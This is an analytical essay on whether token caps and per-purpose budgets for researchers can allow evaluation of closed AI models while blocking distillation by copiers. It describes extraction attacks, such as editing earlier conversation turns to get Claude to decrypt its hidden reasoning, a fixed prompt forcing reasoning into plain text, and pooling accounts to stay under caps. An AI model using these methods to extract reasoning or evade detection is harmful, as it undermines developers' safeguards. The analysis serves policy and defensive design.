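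Training on a model's sampled text and training on its output probabilities have the same objective on average, but *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) points out that they can produce different students when data is limited. A strict cap limits a copier's data, so probabilities may be most useful to copiers under such a cap.

On-policy distillation also relies on these probabilities, and returning only a few of them may not prevent it. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) notes that some methods keep only the teacher's most likely tokens at each position to save storage or computing. A research program that offers probabilities may therefore let participants distill the model in a way that ordinary customers can't.

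### What has to leave and what researchers want to keep

A paper needs plots, feature descriptions and effect sizes, such as how much a behavior changed when the researchers suppressed a feature. Only the descriptions might be large. At an assumed 20 tokens each, they would total 1.3 million tokens for 65,536 features and 320 million for 16 million features. A model other than the one under study can write them, and a paper seldom needs more than a small selection.

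OpenAI has published this kind of work on a closed model. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes an autoencoder with 16 million features for GPT-4. OpenAI's list of releases includes a viewer that lets outsiders look at the GPT-4 features, but it includes the full autoencoders only for GPT-2 small, a much older and weaker model.

| Item | Typical size | Why researchers want it | What it could reveal |
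|---|---|---|---|
| Plots and effect sizes | Kilobytes | To report the result | Very little about the weights |
| Feature descriptions | About 1.3 million tokens for 65,536 features | To explain the result | Which concepts the model represents |
| Probe | 16 kilobytes | To detect one property in new activations | The width and one direction in one layer |
| Dictionary | 2.1 gigabytes per layer | To study and steer the model further | Many directions in one layer |
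| Activations | 16 terabytes per billion tokens per layer | To train new dictionaries and probes | Training signals for a student |

A probe is a simple classifier that detects one property, such as whether a statement is false, from a model's activations. The simplest probe has one weight for each number in the activation, so it is the same size as the activation recorded for a single token.

Researchers want to keep dictionaries because they remain useful after the first paper. *Qwen-Scope* describes a model that switched to Chinese partway through answering an English prompt. The team ranked the features by how active they were, found one for Chinese and suppressed it, which kept the answer in English. The same dictionaries helped the team compare benchmarks, classify toxic text and train models to mix languages less often. Lieberum and colleagues released their dictionaries partly because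 so much earlier work on large models used proprietary ones, which made that work hard for other researchers to build on. However, an outside team that left with a dictionary for a closed model couldn't use it for steering unless they also had access to that model's activations.

Researchers have less reason to download activations. Lieberum and colleagues had to read more than a gibibyte per second from disk to keep one autoencoder training, so storing the data next to the chips that use it is more practical. Downloading 16 terabytes over a one-gigabit connection would take about a day and a half. Most researchers would lose little if the activations stayed where the model runs, as long as they could use them again later.

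Dictionaries are harder to decide about, and the rules on output checking should settle whether one may be taken out. A dictionary for one layer fits on a phone and would let other researchers with access to the model check a published claim. It also contains tens of thousands of directions that the closed model uses internally. Hao and colleagues measured what a student model gains from a teacher's activations but didn't test what it could gain from a dictionary alone.

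## Whether a single cap can separate research from copying

A cap works only if an honest project fits under it and a useful training set doesn't. Let R be the number of tokens the project needs, D the number that would be enough to distill a particular skill, and C the cap. The condition is

R ≤ C < D.

Copiers can also pool what they collect. If N users each take the full allowance and combine their outputs, N × C has to stay below D, so the condition becomes

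R ≤ C < D ÷ N.

A cap C can satisfy this only if N is smaller than D ÷ R. The cheating study needs 50 million tokens and a broad post-training set has about 20 billion, so D ÷ R is 400, and a cap set exactly at the study's needs would hold against up to 399 colluding users. For competition mathematics, which a student model learned from about 10 million tokens, D ÷ R is 0.2, so no cap that allows the study can stop even a single user from collecting enough tokens to copy that skill.

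A token cap doesn't restrict the subject of the output. The study's own text wouldn't teach mathematics, but someone allowed 50 million tokens could use them on math problems.

### The volumes side by side

The table lists the research and distillation volumes in order of size, based on the earlier assumptions of 10,000 tokens per reasoning trace and 500 per chat response.

| Generated tokens | Activity | Purpose |
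|---|---|---|
| Almost none | Recording activations on existing text | Research |
| 4.6 million | Answers from an average model in UltraFeedback | Research |
| **10 million** | **1,000 reasoning traces in competition math** | **Copying** |
| 10.3 million | Intelligence Index, GPT-6 Astra at low effort | Research |
| 41 million | One model's share of the 2025 red-teaming contest | Research |
| 50 million | Cheating study, 5,000 short rollouts | Research |
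| 50 million | 50,000 preference pairs without hidden reasoning | Research |
| 143.7 million | Intelligence Index, Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort | Research |
| 250 million | 50,000 preference pairs with hidden reasoning | Research |
| 392 million | Detecting a one-point difference, per model | Research |
| 900 million | The whole 2025 red-teaming contest, 22 models | Research |
| **1.1 billion** | **OpenThoughts release with 114,000 examples** | **Copying** |
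| **8 billion** | **DeepSeek's set for its compact models** | **Copying** |
| **12 billion** | **Final OpenThoughts set** | **Copying** |
| **20 billion** | **Olmo 3 fine-tuning set** | **Copying** |
| **75.5 billion** | **Alibaba's campaign, at 500 tokens per exchange** | **Copying** |

Every research project here is smaller than the datasets for general reasoning and broad post-training, but almost all are larger than the set of a thousand math traces. A single cap could therefore work against someone who wants to copy a whole assistant, but not against someone who wants one narrow skill that the student model already nearly has.

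### Four caps

| Cap per user | Research that fits | Users needed for 10 million tokens | Users needed for 20 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | Small preference sets, rough comparisons, one red-teamer's work | 2 | 4,000 |
| 100 million | Cheating study, most single benchmark runs | 1 | 200 |
| 1 billion | Everything in the table above | 1 | 20 |
| 20 billion | Everything in the table above, many times over | 1 | 1 |

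A cap of 5 million tokens would stop most serious evaluation. The team studying cheating could run only 500 rollouts, or one attempt at each task under each version of the instructions, and would miss most rare behavior. Astra's low-effort benchmark run would use twice the allowance. The cap would also limit a lone copier to about 500 reasoning traces, but that is half of the set in *s1* and might still teach a model something.

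Under a cap of 100 million tokens, the cheating study would fit twice over, and so would a collection of 50,000 preference pairs if the model doesn't reason before answering. Evaluating Fable 5.1 at maximum effort would exceed the cap, as would evaluating Astra at all five effort settings (140.7 million). Researchers could test fewer settings, but the settings that use the most text are the ones that matter for measuring dangerous skills. Under the same cap, one user could collect ten sets of a thousand traces.

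A cap of 1 billion tokens would allow about seven full benchmark runs at maximum effort. It is only 5% of the 20-billion-token post-training set, but it is 100 times the size of the thousand-trace set. Twenty users who pooled their allowances could collect the full post-training set, and eight could collect as much as DeepSeek used for its compact models.

Under the simplified scaling law given earlier, 5% of the tokens also gives a copier most of the improvement that the full set would. With the same illustrative exponent of 0.3, going from 10 million tokens to 1 billion cuts the removable error to about 25% of what it was, and going on to 20 billion cuts it to about 10%. A copier who stops at 1 billion therefore gets about 83% of the full improvement (0.749 ÷ 0.898).

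A cap of 20 billion fails the condition even without pooling, because one user can take the whole set. It would still have some effect on campaigns of the size Anthropic has reported. Alibaba's campaign, for example, would have needed at least four users.

A cap could therefore allow research and block broad copying if it were set between roughly 150 million tokens, enough for one thorough benchmark run, and 20 billion divided by the number of people who might collude. Copying a skill like cyberattack probably takes more output than copying competition math but less than copying a whole assistant. Anthropic says that Zhipu, the Chinese company also known as Z.ai, distilled cyber skills from leading American models while developing its GLM-5.3 model. unwire.hk reports that Zhipu had over 3.4 million exchanges with Claude, which would be about 1.7 billion tokens at 500 per exchange or 34 billion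 at 10,000. Nobody has shown how much of that text the model needed. If it needed about 1.7 billion tokens, two users with caps of a billion each could have collected enough.

### How many users can pool

The condition depends on N as much as on C, and the reported campaigns show that copiers can get many accounts. Anthropic counted about 24,000 accounts for the three laboratories it named in February. According to unwire.hk, Moonshot sent nearly 300,000 of its customers' requests through 5,380 fake accounts in ten days, while Zhipu used only 273 accounts. Dividing the exchanges by the accounts gives a rough average per account for each campaign.

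| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account | Tokens per account, at 500 to 10,000 per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, ten days | 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 | 28,000 to 560,000 |
| Three laboratories, February | 16 million | 24,000 | 670 | 330,000 to 6.7 million |
| Zhipu, June and July | 3.4 million | 273 | 12,500 | 6.2 million to 125 million |
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | 3,500 | 43,000 | 22 million to 430 million |

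The average account in every campaign would have stayed under a cap of 1 billion tokens. Moonshot's accounts would have stayed under 5 million over those ten days, a cap that already shuts out most evaluations. (The Alibaba row assumes that the same 3,500 accounts handled all of the traffic. If there were more, each one wrote less.)

A per-user cap is therefore only as good as the check on who the users are. A research program can check this much better than a public API can, because it can ask for an institution, a project and a named person responsible for it. The program only has to set an upper limit on how many participants could be colluding, rather than assume that all of them are. With a cap of 1 billion the limit is 19, which a program that is sure of its participants could accept.

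Users can also pool outputs from different companies' models. If twenty users each take a billion tokens from a different developer's model, together they have a 20-billion-token dataset, and no developer has seen more than 5% of it. Toner (2026), in written testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, recommended that efforts against distillation focus on measures that also help against other threats, such as sharing threat intelligence and helping companies monitor misuse. Sharing threat intelligence would at least let companies notice when the same people hold several allowances.

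### What moves the window

The analysis above depends on one set of assumptions about research and students. The table below changes them one at a time, starting from the cheating study and a broad post-training set. The last column is D ÷ R, the number of colluding users that would defeat a cap set exactly at the study's needs.

| Assumption | R, generated tokens | D, generated tokens | Colluding users who defeat the cap |
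|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 million | 20 billion | 400 |
| Rollouts of 500 steps instead of 20 | 1.25 billion | 20 billion | 16 |
| The same allowance every year for five years | 250 million | 20 billion | 80 |
| Four fifths of the output hidden | 50 million | 100 billion | 2,000 |
| Students that need a tenth as much text | 50 million | 2 billion | 40 |

Longer agent runs are the biggest problem for a single cap. At 250,000 written tokens each, 5,000 rollouts of 500 steps produce 1.25 billion tokens, which is already over the most generous cap that offered any protection. Agents are getting better at long tasks, so honest requests will probably keep growing. The text from longer runs is also more useful to a copier, because developers want their own agents to learn from long, successful runs.

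Evaluators can reasonably ask for a new allowance every year, because they have to repeat their tests on every new model. But a copier with the same allowance can keep the old text and add to it each year. Some of the old text will be less useful for training by then, but not all of it, since student models in the OpenThoughts experiments sometimes learned more from a weaker teacher model. A lifetime cap would limit the total a copier could collect, but it would also prevent evaluators who reached it from testing any more models.

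Hiding a model's reasoning lets the developer set a higher cap. If only a fifth of what the model writes reaches the user, a copier must generate 100 billion tokens to collect 20 billion, so the cap can be five times as high for the same protection. Hiding the reasoning may also make it possible again for a cap to separate research from the copying of narrow skills, since the thousand traces worked because they contained the reasoning. Both benefits depend on the reasoning staying hidden, and until recently it often didn't. OpenAI tested whether automated attackers could recover reasoning that a model had produced for an earlier prompt. The attackers succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. A research program that gives its participants the raw reasoning loses the fivefold advantage.

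Student models are the hardest part to forecast. Better base models lower D, but if Lambert is right that a post-training set could reasonably be ten times the size of Olmo 3's, frontier developers may want more text than before. Both could happen, so a cap might become better at stopping a rival from catching up while becoming worse at stopping someone from copying what a 2026 model can do.

With all four changes at once, the study would need 6.25 billion tokens over five years and the copier would need 10 billion. If the cap were just high enough to allow the study, two colluding users could together collect enough tokens to copy the model.

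### What research programs allow now

Current programs for researchers set much smaller budgets than these, for reasons that seem to have more to do with money than with distillation. In August 2026, OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offered up to $1,000 in API credits for work on topics such as alignment, misuse and interpretability. The credits last 12 months, and researchers can't extend or renew them. OpenAI reviews applications once every three months, so a team that finds something odd in a new model may wait nearly that long for more OpenAI credits to investigate it.

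At the illustrative prices used earlier ($25 per million output tokens), $1,000 would buy 40 million generated tokens if input cost nothing. Agent runs cost more per generated token because of the re-reading. At $0.68 to $2.65 for each 20-step run, $1,000 would pay for about 377 to 1,470 runs, or roughly 4 to 15 million generated tokens. The cheating study would cost $3,400 to $13,250.

That puts the grant close to the 5-million-token cap, too small for the study but still about the size of a dataset that can teach a narrow skill. But the grant isn't a cap. Researchers who run out of credits can pay for more, as can anyone with an account. Twenty billion output tokens would cost $500,000 at the same price, plus the cost of input tokens, which is little for a company that trains large models. A limit on researchers alone would do almost nothing to protect text that any customer can buy. It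 would matter for access that isn't sold to customers, such as raw reasoning, token probabilities or a model with its safeguards turned off.

OpenAI's larger program provides ChatGPT seats rather than API credits. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) announced free access for 100,000 researchers at selected institutions. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, an approved researcher gets three Plus seats for up to a year, one for themselves and two for academic collaborators. Applicants need to have published in the past three years, and they sign in with an institutional email address. Their usage limits depend on the award.

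If the cap condition had to hold for all 100,000 researchers at once, each could have fewer than 200,000 tokens, or 400 chat answers of ordinary length. OpenAI, like anyone running such a program, evidently doesn't assume that all its members are conspiring. The checks on publications and email addresses guard against coordinated copying, which the volume limit can't prevent.

### Anthropic's defenses of October 2026

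Anthropic tries to recognize attempts to extract reasoning and restricts the accounts that make them, rather than relying on a single cap. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claims that "early evidence" shows distillers harvesting around 90 to 99% less data. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* specifies that this figure refers to reasoning tokens, of which distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer.

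The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic controls how reasoning data can move between accounts, runs a two-stage classifier that blocks extraction attempts, and restricts persistent abusers through bans, usage caps and charges for blocked queries. Anthropic applies the usage caps last, after it has reason to suspect someone.

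Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes how a customer could get Claude to decrypt and print its encrypted reasoning by editing the earlier part of a conversation before sending the reasoning back. To prevent this, the API now checks that each encrypted block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it, and returns an error if they differ. The check applies to every API account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1 and the 5.5 versions of Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, it applies only to accounts created since August 31, 2026. On some of these models, a block also works only for the account that created it or a linked one, so a distiller can't move harvested transcripts to a new account after a ban.

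Alibaba's method was cruder. According to unwire.hk, its operators added a fixed prompt to every request to make Claude write out its reasoning as ordinary text. Checking blocks wouldn't stop that, so the classifier presumably has to catch it. Anthropic puts the classifier's false-positive rate below 0.1% and says the system is about as robust as the one that keeps Claude from helping to build bioweapons.

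Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* notes that these measurements all come from Anthropic's internal evaluations and that the company admits it doesn't know how long the defenses will hold against new techniques. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it detects, so if some distillers have switched to a method it hasn't noticed, the true fall is smaller than the reported one.

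Even if the percentage is accurate, it doesn't show whether the remainder is below D. A campaign that used to extract 1 billion reasoning tokens would still get 10 to 100 million, one to ten times as many as the thousand math traces contain. A campaign that used to extract 100 billion would get 1 to 10 billion, less than the broad post-training set. The defenses therefore have the same asymmetry as the cap, but they leave most customers unaffected, which no cap low enough to matter could do.

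### What the defenses cost researchers

A false-positive rate of 0.1% is low for somebody who asks a few questions a day. The cheating study makes 100,000 requests (5,000 rollouts of 20 steps). If the rate applies per request, up to 100 would fail by mistake, and if each failure ended its rollout, the team would lose about 2% of its data. Losing that much at random would be tolerable, but the failures probably wouldn't be random, because a classifier that looks for attempts to extract reasoning is more likely to misfire on researchers who ask a model about its reasoning, and the missing rollouts could be the interesting ones.

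The researcher may also have to pay for a request blocked by mistake. Clubic reports that since September 24 Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests even when the model produced no answer. The sums are small for one team, and Anthropic has given up revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of traffic.

The checks on reasoning blocks could be more of a nuisance. Changing an earlier message to see what the model does next is an ordinary experiment, but Anthropic now rejects that edit. Researchers can have the API drop the affected blocks instead, but then Claude continues without its earlier reasoning, so the experiment measures something slightly different. Anthropic warns that dropping blocks can significantly increase output tokens, which would use up any cap sooner. Researchers at another university who continued the conversation from a shared transcript would also lose the reasoning,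 unless the two accounts were linked.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, warns that a badly drafted law against distillation could criminalize standard academic benchmarking. A law that defined distillation by volume could easily do this, because any threshold low enough to cover a thousand reasoning traces would also cover a low-effort run of the Intelligence Index.

### Whether cost and delay are worth having

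Even if the defenses work as well as Anthropic hopes, they wouldn't be enough, according to RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (September 2026). It argues that technical measures can make distillation more expensive or the resulting models worse, but alone are unlikely to change the incentives that make distillation attractive, and that governments might need broader policy tools. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the policy institute IAPS, similarly calls industry defenses necessary but says they can't impose costs high enough to change what adversaries want to do.

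The prices support this for large laboratories. If a billion-token cap forces a copier to find twenty identities instead of one, the added expense is small compared with the cost of training a large model. Even ten times the $500,000 bill would be cheap for a company that expects to save months of research.

But a defense can be worth having without removing anyone's incentive. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, which RAND also published, models actors who compare what an AI capability is worth to them with what it costs to acquire. As the cost falls, more of them find it worth acquiring. By the same logic, a measure that raises the cost keeps out the actors with the least money or the least use for the capability. A small criminal group might give up, though a national champion would carry on. This doesn't conflict with RAND's claim, which is about whether technical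 measures are sufficient.

Delay is easier to estimate. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign collected nearly 3 million exchanges a day, The Straits Times reported in September. At 500 tokens each, that is 1.5 billion tokens a day, enough for a 20-billion-token set in about two weeks. Cutting the daily volume tenfold would stretch this to more than four months, and cutting it a hundredfold would stretch it to more than three and a half years. At 10,000 tokens per exchange, the same set would take less than a day at full speed, about a week after a tenfold cut, and a little over two months after a hundredfold cut. A four-month delay matters because developers release new models several times a year, and a copier who is always working from an older model is a weaker competitor.

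The delay hardly matters for a narrow skill. At 1.5 billion tokens a day, collecting ten million tokens takes about ten minutes. A defense that slowed collection a hundredfold would extend that to 16 hours.

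## Separate budgets for each research purpose

A single cap has to be large enough for the biggest honest project, so it gives smaller projects more tokens than they need, and someone could use the extra tokens to distill the model. The developer can instead set a per-purpose budget for each declared activity, based on what that activity needs. A team that only records activations would get almost no generated tokens, while a team evaluating a coding agent would get tens of millions.

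For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed earlier studies and interviewed AI researchers. They found that the access researchers require varies greatly by field, which gives some support for setting a separate budget for each purpose. No developer appears to have published such a scheme. Only parts of one exist, in programs that give researchers free credits or relax the safeguards for security professionals.

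### How the scheme would run

The procedure would have five steps:

1. The team declares a protocol, which states the model, the tasks, the number of attempts, the longest response it needs, what it wants to keep and when it will finish.
2. The developer computes a budget by multiplying attempts by tokens per attempt, and adds a margin for failed runs.
3. The team registers its prompts in advance if they are fixed. Otherwise a reviewer reads a random sample of them during the project.
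4. The team uses a separate API key for each activity, and the developer counts the tokens under each key and stops serving it at the limit.
5. If the team needs more, it explains why, and a reviewer recalculates the budget.

Registration works well for benchmarks. The team could keep its questions secret by registering only a fingerprint of each one, which is a short code computed from the text. The API would then compare these fingerprints with incoming prompts. Registration works less well for agents, because every message after the first contains tool results that nobody can know in advance. It doesn't work at all for red-teamers, who make up their prompts as they go.

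Sampling can cover those cases. If a fraction f of the prompts don't belong to the declared project and a reviewer reads n of them at random, the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. Suppose the reviewer reads 200 of 20,000 red-teaming prompts. If 5% of them were meant for a training set, the reviewer would almost certainly see one. If only 1% were, the chance would be 87%, but the copier would have gained just 200 answers. This assumes that the reviewer can recognize such a prompt.

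It is easy to calculate how many tokens an extension requires, but harder to judge whether the team needs it. A team that has 44 million tokens to detect a 3-point difference between two models may decide that it needs to detect a 2-point difference. The formula for comparisons then gives 9,800 attempts, or 98 million tokens, which the reviewer can confirm in a minute. But the reviewer can't use the formula to judge whether the extra precision matters. A copier could claim to need a 1-point difference, and the same formula would give 392 million tokens.

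### The nearest existing programs

The research programs grant money rather than a separate token budget for each purpose. OpenAI's $1,000 limit is the same for every topic. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, the company checks that the proposal fits the program's priorities and that the applicant and institution are real. Researchers who need more submit a new application and describe their progress, which is the closest these programs come to a reviewed extension.

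Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) describes a similar grant for work on AI safety and alignment. Successful applicants normally get $1,000 in credits, and a program with many researchers shares one account. A research group could therefore spend the whole grant on red-teaming and have nothing left for evaluation. Red-teamers are not exempt from the usage policy, so Anthropic may act against their accounts for doing the work they described.

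Programs for security work require applicants to say much more about their purpose. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, has three tiers. The lowest covers defensive work such as malware analysis, the middle one covers authorized attacks on an organization's own systems, and the highest covers tests of critical infrastructure such as power grids. Applicants describe their work and prove who they are. For the middle tier, an organization also needs evidence such as a testing accreditation or a redacted test report, and can give access to no more than 75 people. Anthropic requires most participants to accept data retention so that it can look for misuse.

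Under the program, a firm that does security work for clients needs separate approval, and its clients usually receive only finished reports, not the model's raw text. But the program sets no token budget, so a company with 75 approved testers could generate as much as it can pay for.

| Part of the scheme | Research credits | Vetted security access |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Team and research topic | Type of security work, with evidence for higher tiers |
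| Limit | Usually $1,000 | Number of users and permitted activities |
| Checking | Ordinary enforcement of usage rules | Identity checks and retained data |
| More access | New application | Application for a higher tier |

The security programs also show how long reviews can take. Anthropic aims to complete lowest-tier reviews in two days and middle-tier reviews in two weeks, but high demand is delaying the middle tier. It has no target time for highest-tier reviews, which it carries out with the US government. A developer that reviewed research protocols as thoroughly would need staff who understand experimental design as well as security.

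### One project with four budgets

Suppose a university team wants to study a new closed model in four ways. It will test whether the model programs better than an older one, whose results it already has. It will also try to talk the model into breaking its rules, ask people which of its answers they prefer, and look for the internal features behind its behavior. If the coding attempts resemble the 20-step run, the red-teaming prompts average 500 tokens and the preference prompts average 100, the budgets look like this:

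| Activity | Calculation | Generated tokens | Processed tokens | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 4,356 attempts × 10,000 tokens | 44 million | 2.1 billion | Registered tasks only |
| Red-teaming | 20,000 attempts × 500 tokens | 10 million | 20 million | Short responses, sampled prompts |
| Preference data | 50,000 pairs × 2 × 500 tokens | 50 million | 60 million | Short responses, registered prompts |
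| Interpretability | Existing text | Almost none | 1 billion | No long responses |
| Total | | 104 million | 3.2 billion | |

At the illustrative price of $25 per million output tokens, the generated text alone would cost $2,600, more than twice the usual grant from either company.

The benefit of separate budgets depends on what the developer would otherwise have counted. A single pooled allowance of processed tokens would have to be 3.2 billion per team. A copier could use that on 100-token questions with 10,000-token answers, so that the model wrote about 99% of the tokens. Seven such teams could collect the 20 billion tokens of a broad post-training set. Under separate budgets, each team could generate only 104 million tokens, so it would take 193 teams, mainly because a team can't use its reading tokens for writing.

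The gain over a pooled allowance of 104 million generated tokens is smaller. Someone could use that pool to collect 10,400 answers of 10,000 tokens each, about ten times as many as the set from which a student model learned competition mathematics. With separate budgets, only the evaluation allows answers that long, so anyone could collect at most 4,356, all on registered tasks. That is less than half as many but still four times the size of the mathematics set, so the cap condition still fails for narrow skills.

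Separate budgets also reduce the total number of tokens that a whole program can generate. If a hundred teams were split evenly among the four activities, a uniform cap would have to be 50 million tokens per team to accommodate those collecting preferences. The hundred teams could then generate 5 billion tokens in total, compared with 2.6 billion under separate budgets.

Researchers would lose some flexibility in return. A red-teamer who notices a strange behavior in the model may want to measure it properly the same week. The team could do that under a pooled budget, but with separate budgets it would have to request an extension. If that took as long as one of OpenAI's quarterly grants, the model might be out of date before the team could begin.

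### The same text can serve both purposes

The weakest part of the scheme is the declaration. Suppose the team asks an agent to repair 4,356 faults in open-source software and saves every command, edit and test result to learn why the agent fails. Someone building a coding model would want the same tasks and records. A copier could submit the team's protocol word for word, run the evaluation correctly, publish the scores and then train on the transcripts. None of the prompts would look suspicious to a reviewer.

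The usual signs of distillation don't help much here, because a coding benchmark shows them too. Anthropic lists massive volume concentrated in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts, and content that matches what is most valuable for training. A coding benchmark tests one ability, often wraps every task in the same instructions, and covers work that developers very much want their models to do well. At 20 requests per attempt, the team's evaluation would involve 87,120 requests, and Anthropic's example of a suspicious pattern is a prompt that arrives in tens of thousands of variations.

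In that example, though, the variations came from hundreds of coordinated accounts, whereas a research team would normally use one account. Anthropic also found synchronized traffic and shared payment methods among the accounts it linked to DeepSeek, and it traced some of them to individual researchers through request metadata. So the users' identity was at least as informative as what they asked.

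OpenAI came to a similar view of security work. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) points out that "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from someone who wants to fix a program or from someone who wants to break into it, so the company bases access on identity and trust. By April, according to *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI was extending the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, with more permissive models for those who went through further checks. It also warned that it might restrict customers who don't let it retain their data, since it would see less of what they were doing.

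Identity checks can fail too. Anthropic said in February that it had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups because people most often exploited these routes to set up fraudulent accounts. Per-purpose budgets would make the research route even more attractive and show an impostor which activity to declare. Evaluation would be the obvious choice because it comes with the longest responses.

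Defenses against distillation can also flag honest evaluators. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) advises developers to watch for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance and for throughput on the scale of a large company. A university team that gets its API key on Friday and runs a benchmark over the weekend would match both descriptions.

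The three agencies also recommend subtly altering the responses to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training. An evaluation team mistaken for distillers could unknowingly measure the altered responses and might report a weakness that the model doesn't have. According to the advisory, distillers already use sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures, but a university team would have little reason to suspect it needed those checks. If the team declares its protocol, a developer that expects 87,120 requests on a certain weekend can leave those responses unaltered. This is probably the best argument for declaring a protocol, even if the declaration can't prove good intentions.

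The purpose of outputs can also change after a project ends. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign actors have bought conversation logs from legitimate accounts. A team could declare its purpose truthfully, and a former member could still sell the transcripts months later. Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps* notes that evaluators may keep their access indefinitely if there are no standard procedures for revoking it. An end date in the protocol would fix the problem of lingering access, but it wouldn't prevent the sale of transcripts.

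A developer could still make false declarations harder by asking for results before granting the next budget, much as OpenAI asks applicants for details of their progress. An impostor would then have to do some real research, or at least fake it convincingly, though a large laboratory could easily do that.

### Why capability has no privacy budget

Ideally, the developer would measure how much of a skill each response gives away and stop answering when the total got too high. Differential privacy is a measure of this kind for personal data, and it puts a formal limit on what repeated queries reveal about any one person.

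The method adds random noise to every answer from a database, so that the answers look nearly the same whether or not a given person's record is included. For any set of possible answers A,

P(answer in A, with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(answer in A, without it),

and the same has to hold with the two sides swapped. The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy cost of the query. At ε = 0.1, a person's record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%.

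Suppose a university lets outsiders ask how many of its students have admitted to cheating, and adds noise to each answer with a standard deviation of about 14 (ε = 0.1 for a simple count). An outsider who knows about every student except one can't work out whether that student admitted to cheating, because one student changes the count by at most one, much less than the noise. But if the outsider asks 100 times, gets fresh noise each time and averages the answers, the noise falls to about 1.4 and the average starts to reveal whether that student admitted to cheating.

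Privacy losses add up across queries. If the noise in each answer is independent, the probabilities of two answers multiply, so the limit on the ratio becomes e^ε × e^ε = e^(2ε), and the total privacy loss is 2ε. A hundred queries at 0.1 each bring the total to 10 and raise the limit on the ratio from about 1.1 to about 22,000, which is too high to protect anyone. More refined accounting gives a lower total for long series of queries, but the total still rises. The database's owner sets a maximum total in advance and stops answering when the queries have used it up. The guarantee holds regardless of what the outsiders already know and what they later do with the answers.

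Nothing comparable exists for capability, partly because differential privacy hides individuals but lets general patterns through, and a skill is a general pattern. Applying the formula to a model with the skill and a model without it would require their answers to look almost the same. An evaluator then couldn't tell which model had the skill, which is what the evaluation is meant to determine.

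The value of a set of answers isn't the sum of their individual values either. Once a contest has collected 37,500 chats about one forbidden question, one more adds almost nothing. But final activations reveal much more to someone who also has the model's output matrix. The value of a thousand reasoning traces also depends heavily on the student model, whereas a privacy guarantee holds no matter who is asking.

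The maximum information that outputs can carry is one limit that does add up across budgets and holds for any student model. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most about 17 bits, so 10 million tokens carry at most about 21 megabytes. But this limit is just a token cap in different units, so it is the same for 10 million tokens of refusals as for 10 million tokens of worked solutions.

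OpenAI's experiment on cyber skills is the closest thing to a real measurement. A developer could likewise train a student on a sample of a project's transcripts and test what it had learned. If the student improved at coding, the developer would know that a student could learn at least that much from the transcripts. If it didn't improve, someone copying the model with a better student or training method might still succeed. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as an open research question how different forms of access affect the risk of model theft or duplication. Two years later, there is more evidence about particular students and skills, but still no general unit for a budget.

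### Who decides how much a critic gets

A developer that sets research budgets also sets them for people who want to show that its models are unsafe. It could undermine a critical study without rejecting it, by granting too few tokens. If the university team asked for 44 million tokens and got 4 million, it could make about 400 attempts and would have only about a 13% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points between the models. The paper would probably report no significant difference, and the developer could still say that it had supported the research.

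Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues raised this concern about access programs in general in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). They reported that researchers had a strong impression that knowing people at OpenAI helped applicants get into its programs, while those without connections might never hear back. To their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Their evidence of favoritism comes from informal conversations, and they acknowledge that their sample was skewed.

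Some current rules fit the complaint, however. Anthropic gives credits only for topics it considers high priority and doesn't explain rejections. Researchers who already work closely with an Anthropic employee can get an exemption from the usage policy through an internal process. Others who study jailbreaks can apply to its bug bounty. The company says it receives thousands of applications a month, so the lack of explanations may have more to do with workload than with favoritism, though the result is much the same for a critic without contacts.

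Longpre and colleagues want developers to promise a legal safe harbor against lawsuits and a technical safe harbor against account suspensions to researchers who follow agreed rules on disclosing what they find. The technical promise includes a commitment not to limit research on the grounds that it may harm the company's interests. OpenAI extended its legal protection to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft of the proposal.

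They also propose that outside organizations, such as universities, government bodies or civil society groups, decide who gets access. These organizations would give approved researchers access through their own API keys and answer for any misuse. The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which already distributes credits from AI developers, could help choose the partners. The University of Michigan's role as intermediary for researchers using Meta's social media data is a precedent. Bucknall and Trager similarly proposed an API for researchers, with independent review.

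Unlike a single developer, an outside allocator that handled budgets for several companies' models could notice a team drawing a full allowance from each. But it wouldn't see the payment details and traffic patterns that developers use to identify fraudulent accounts. If it has to answer for misuse, it may also become more cautious than the developer would have been. Longpre and colleagues admit that the arrangement does little good if companies choose only a few partners or leave out the critical ones.

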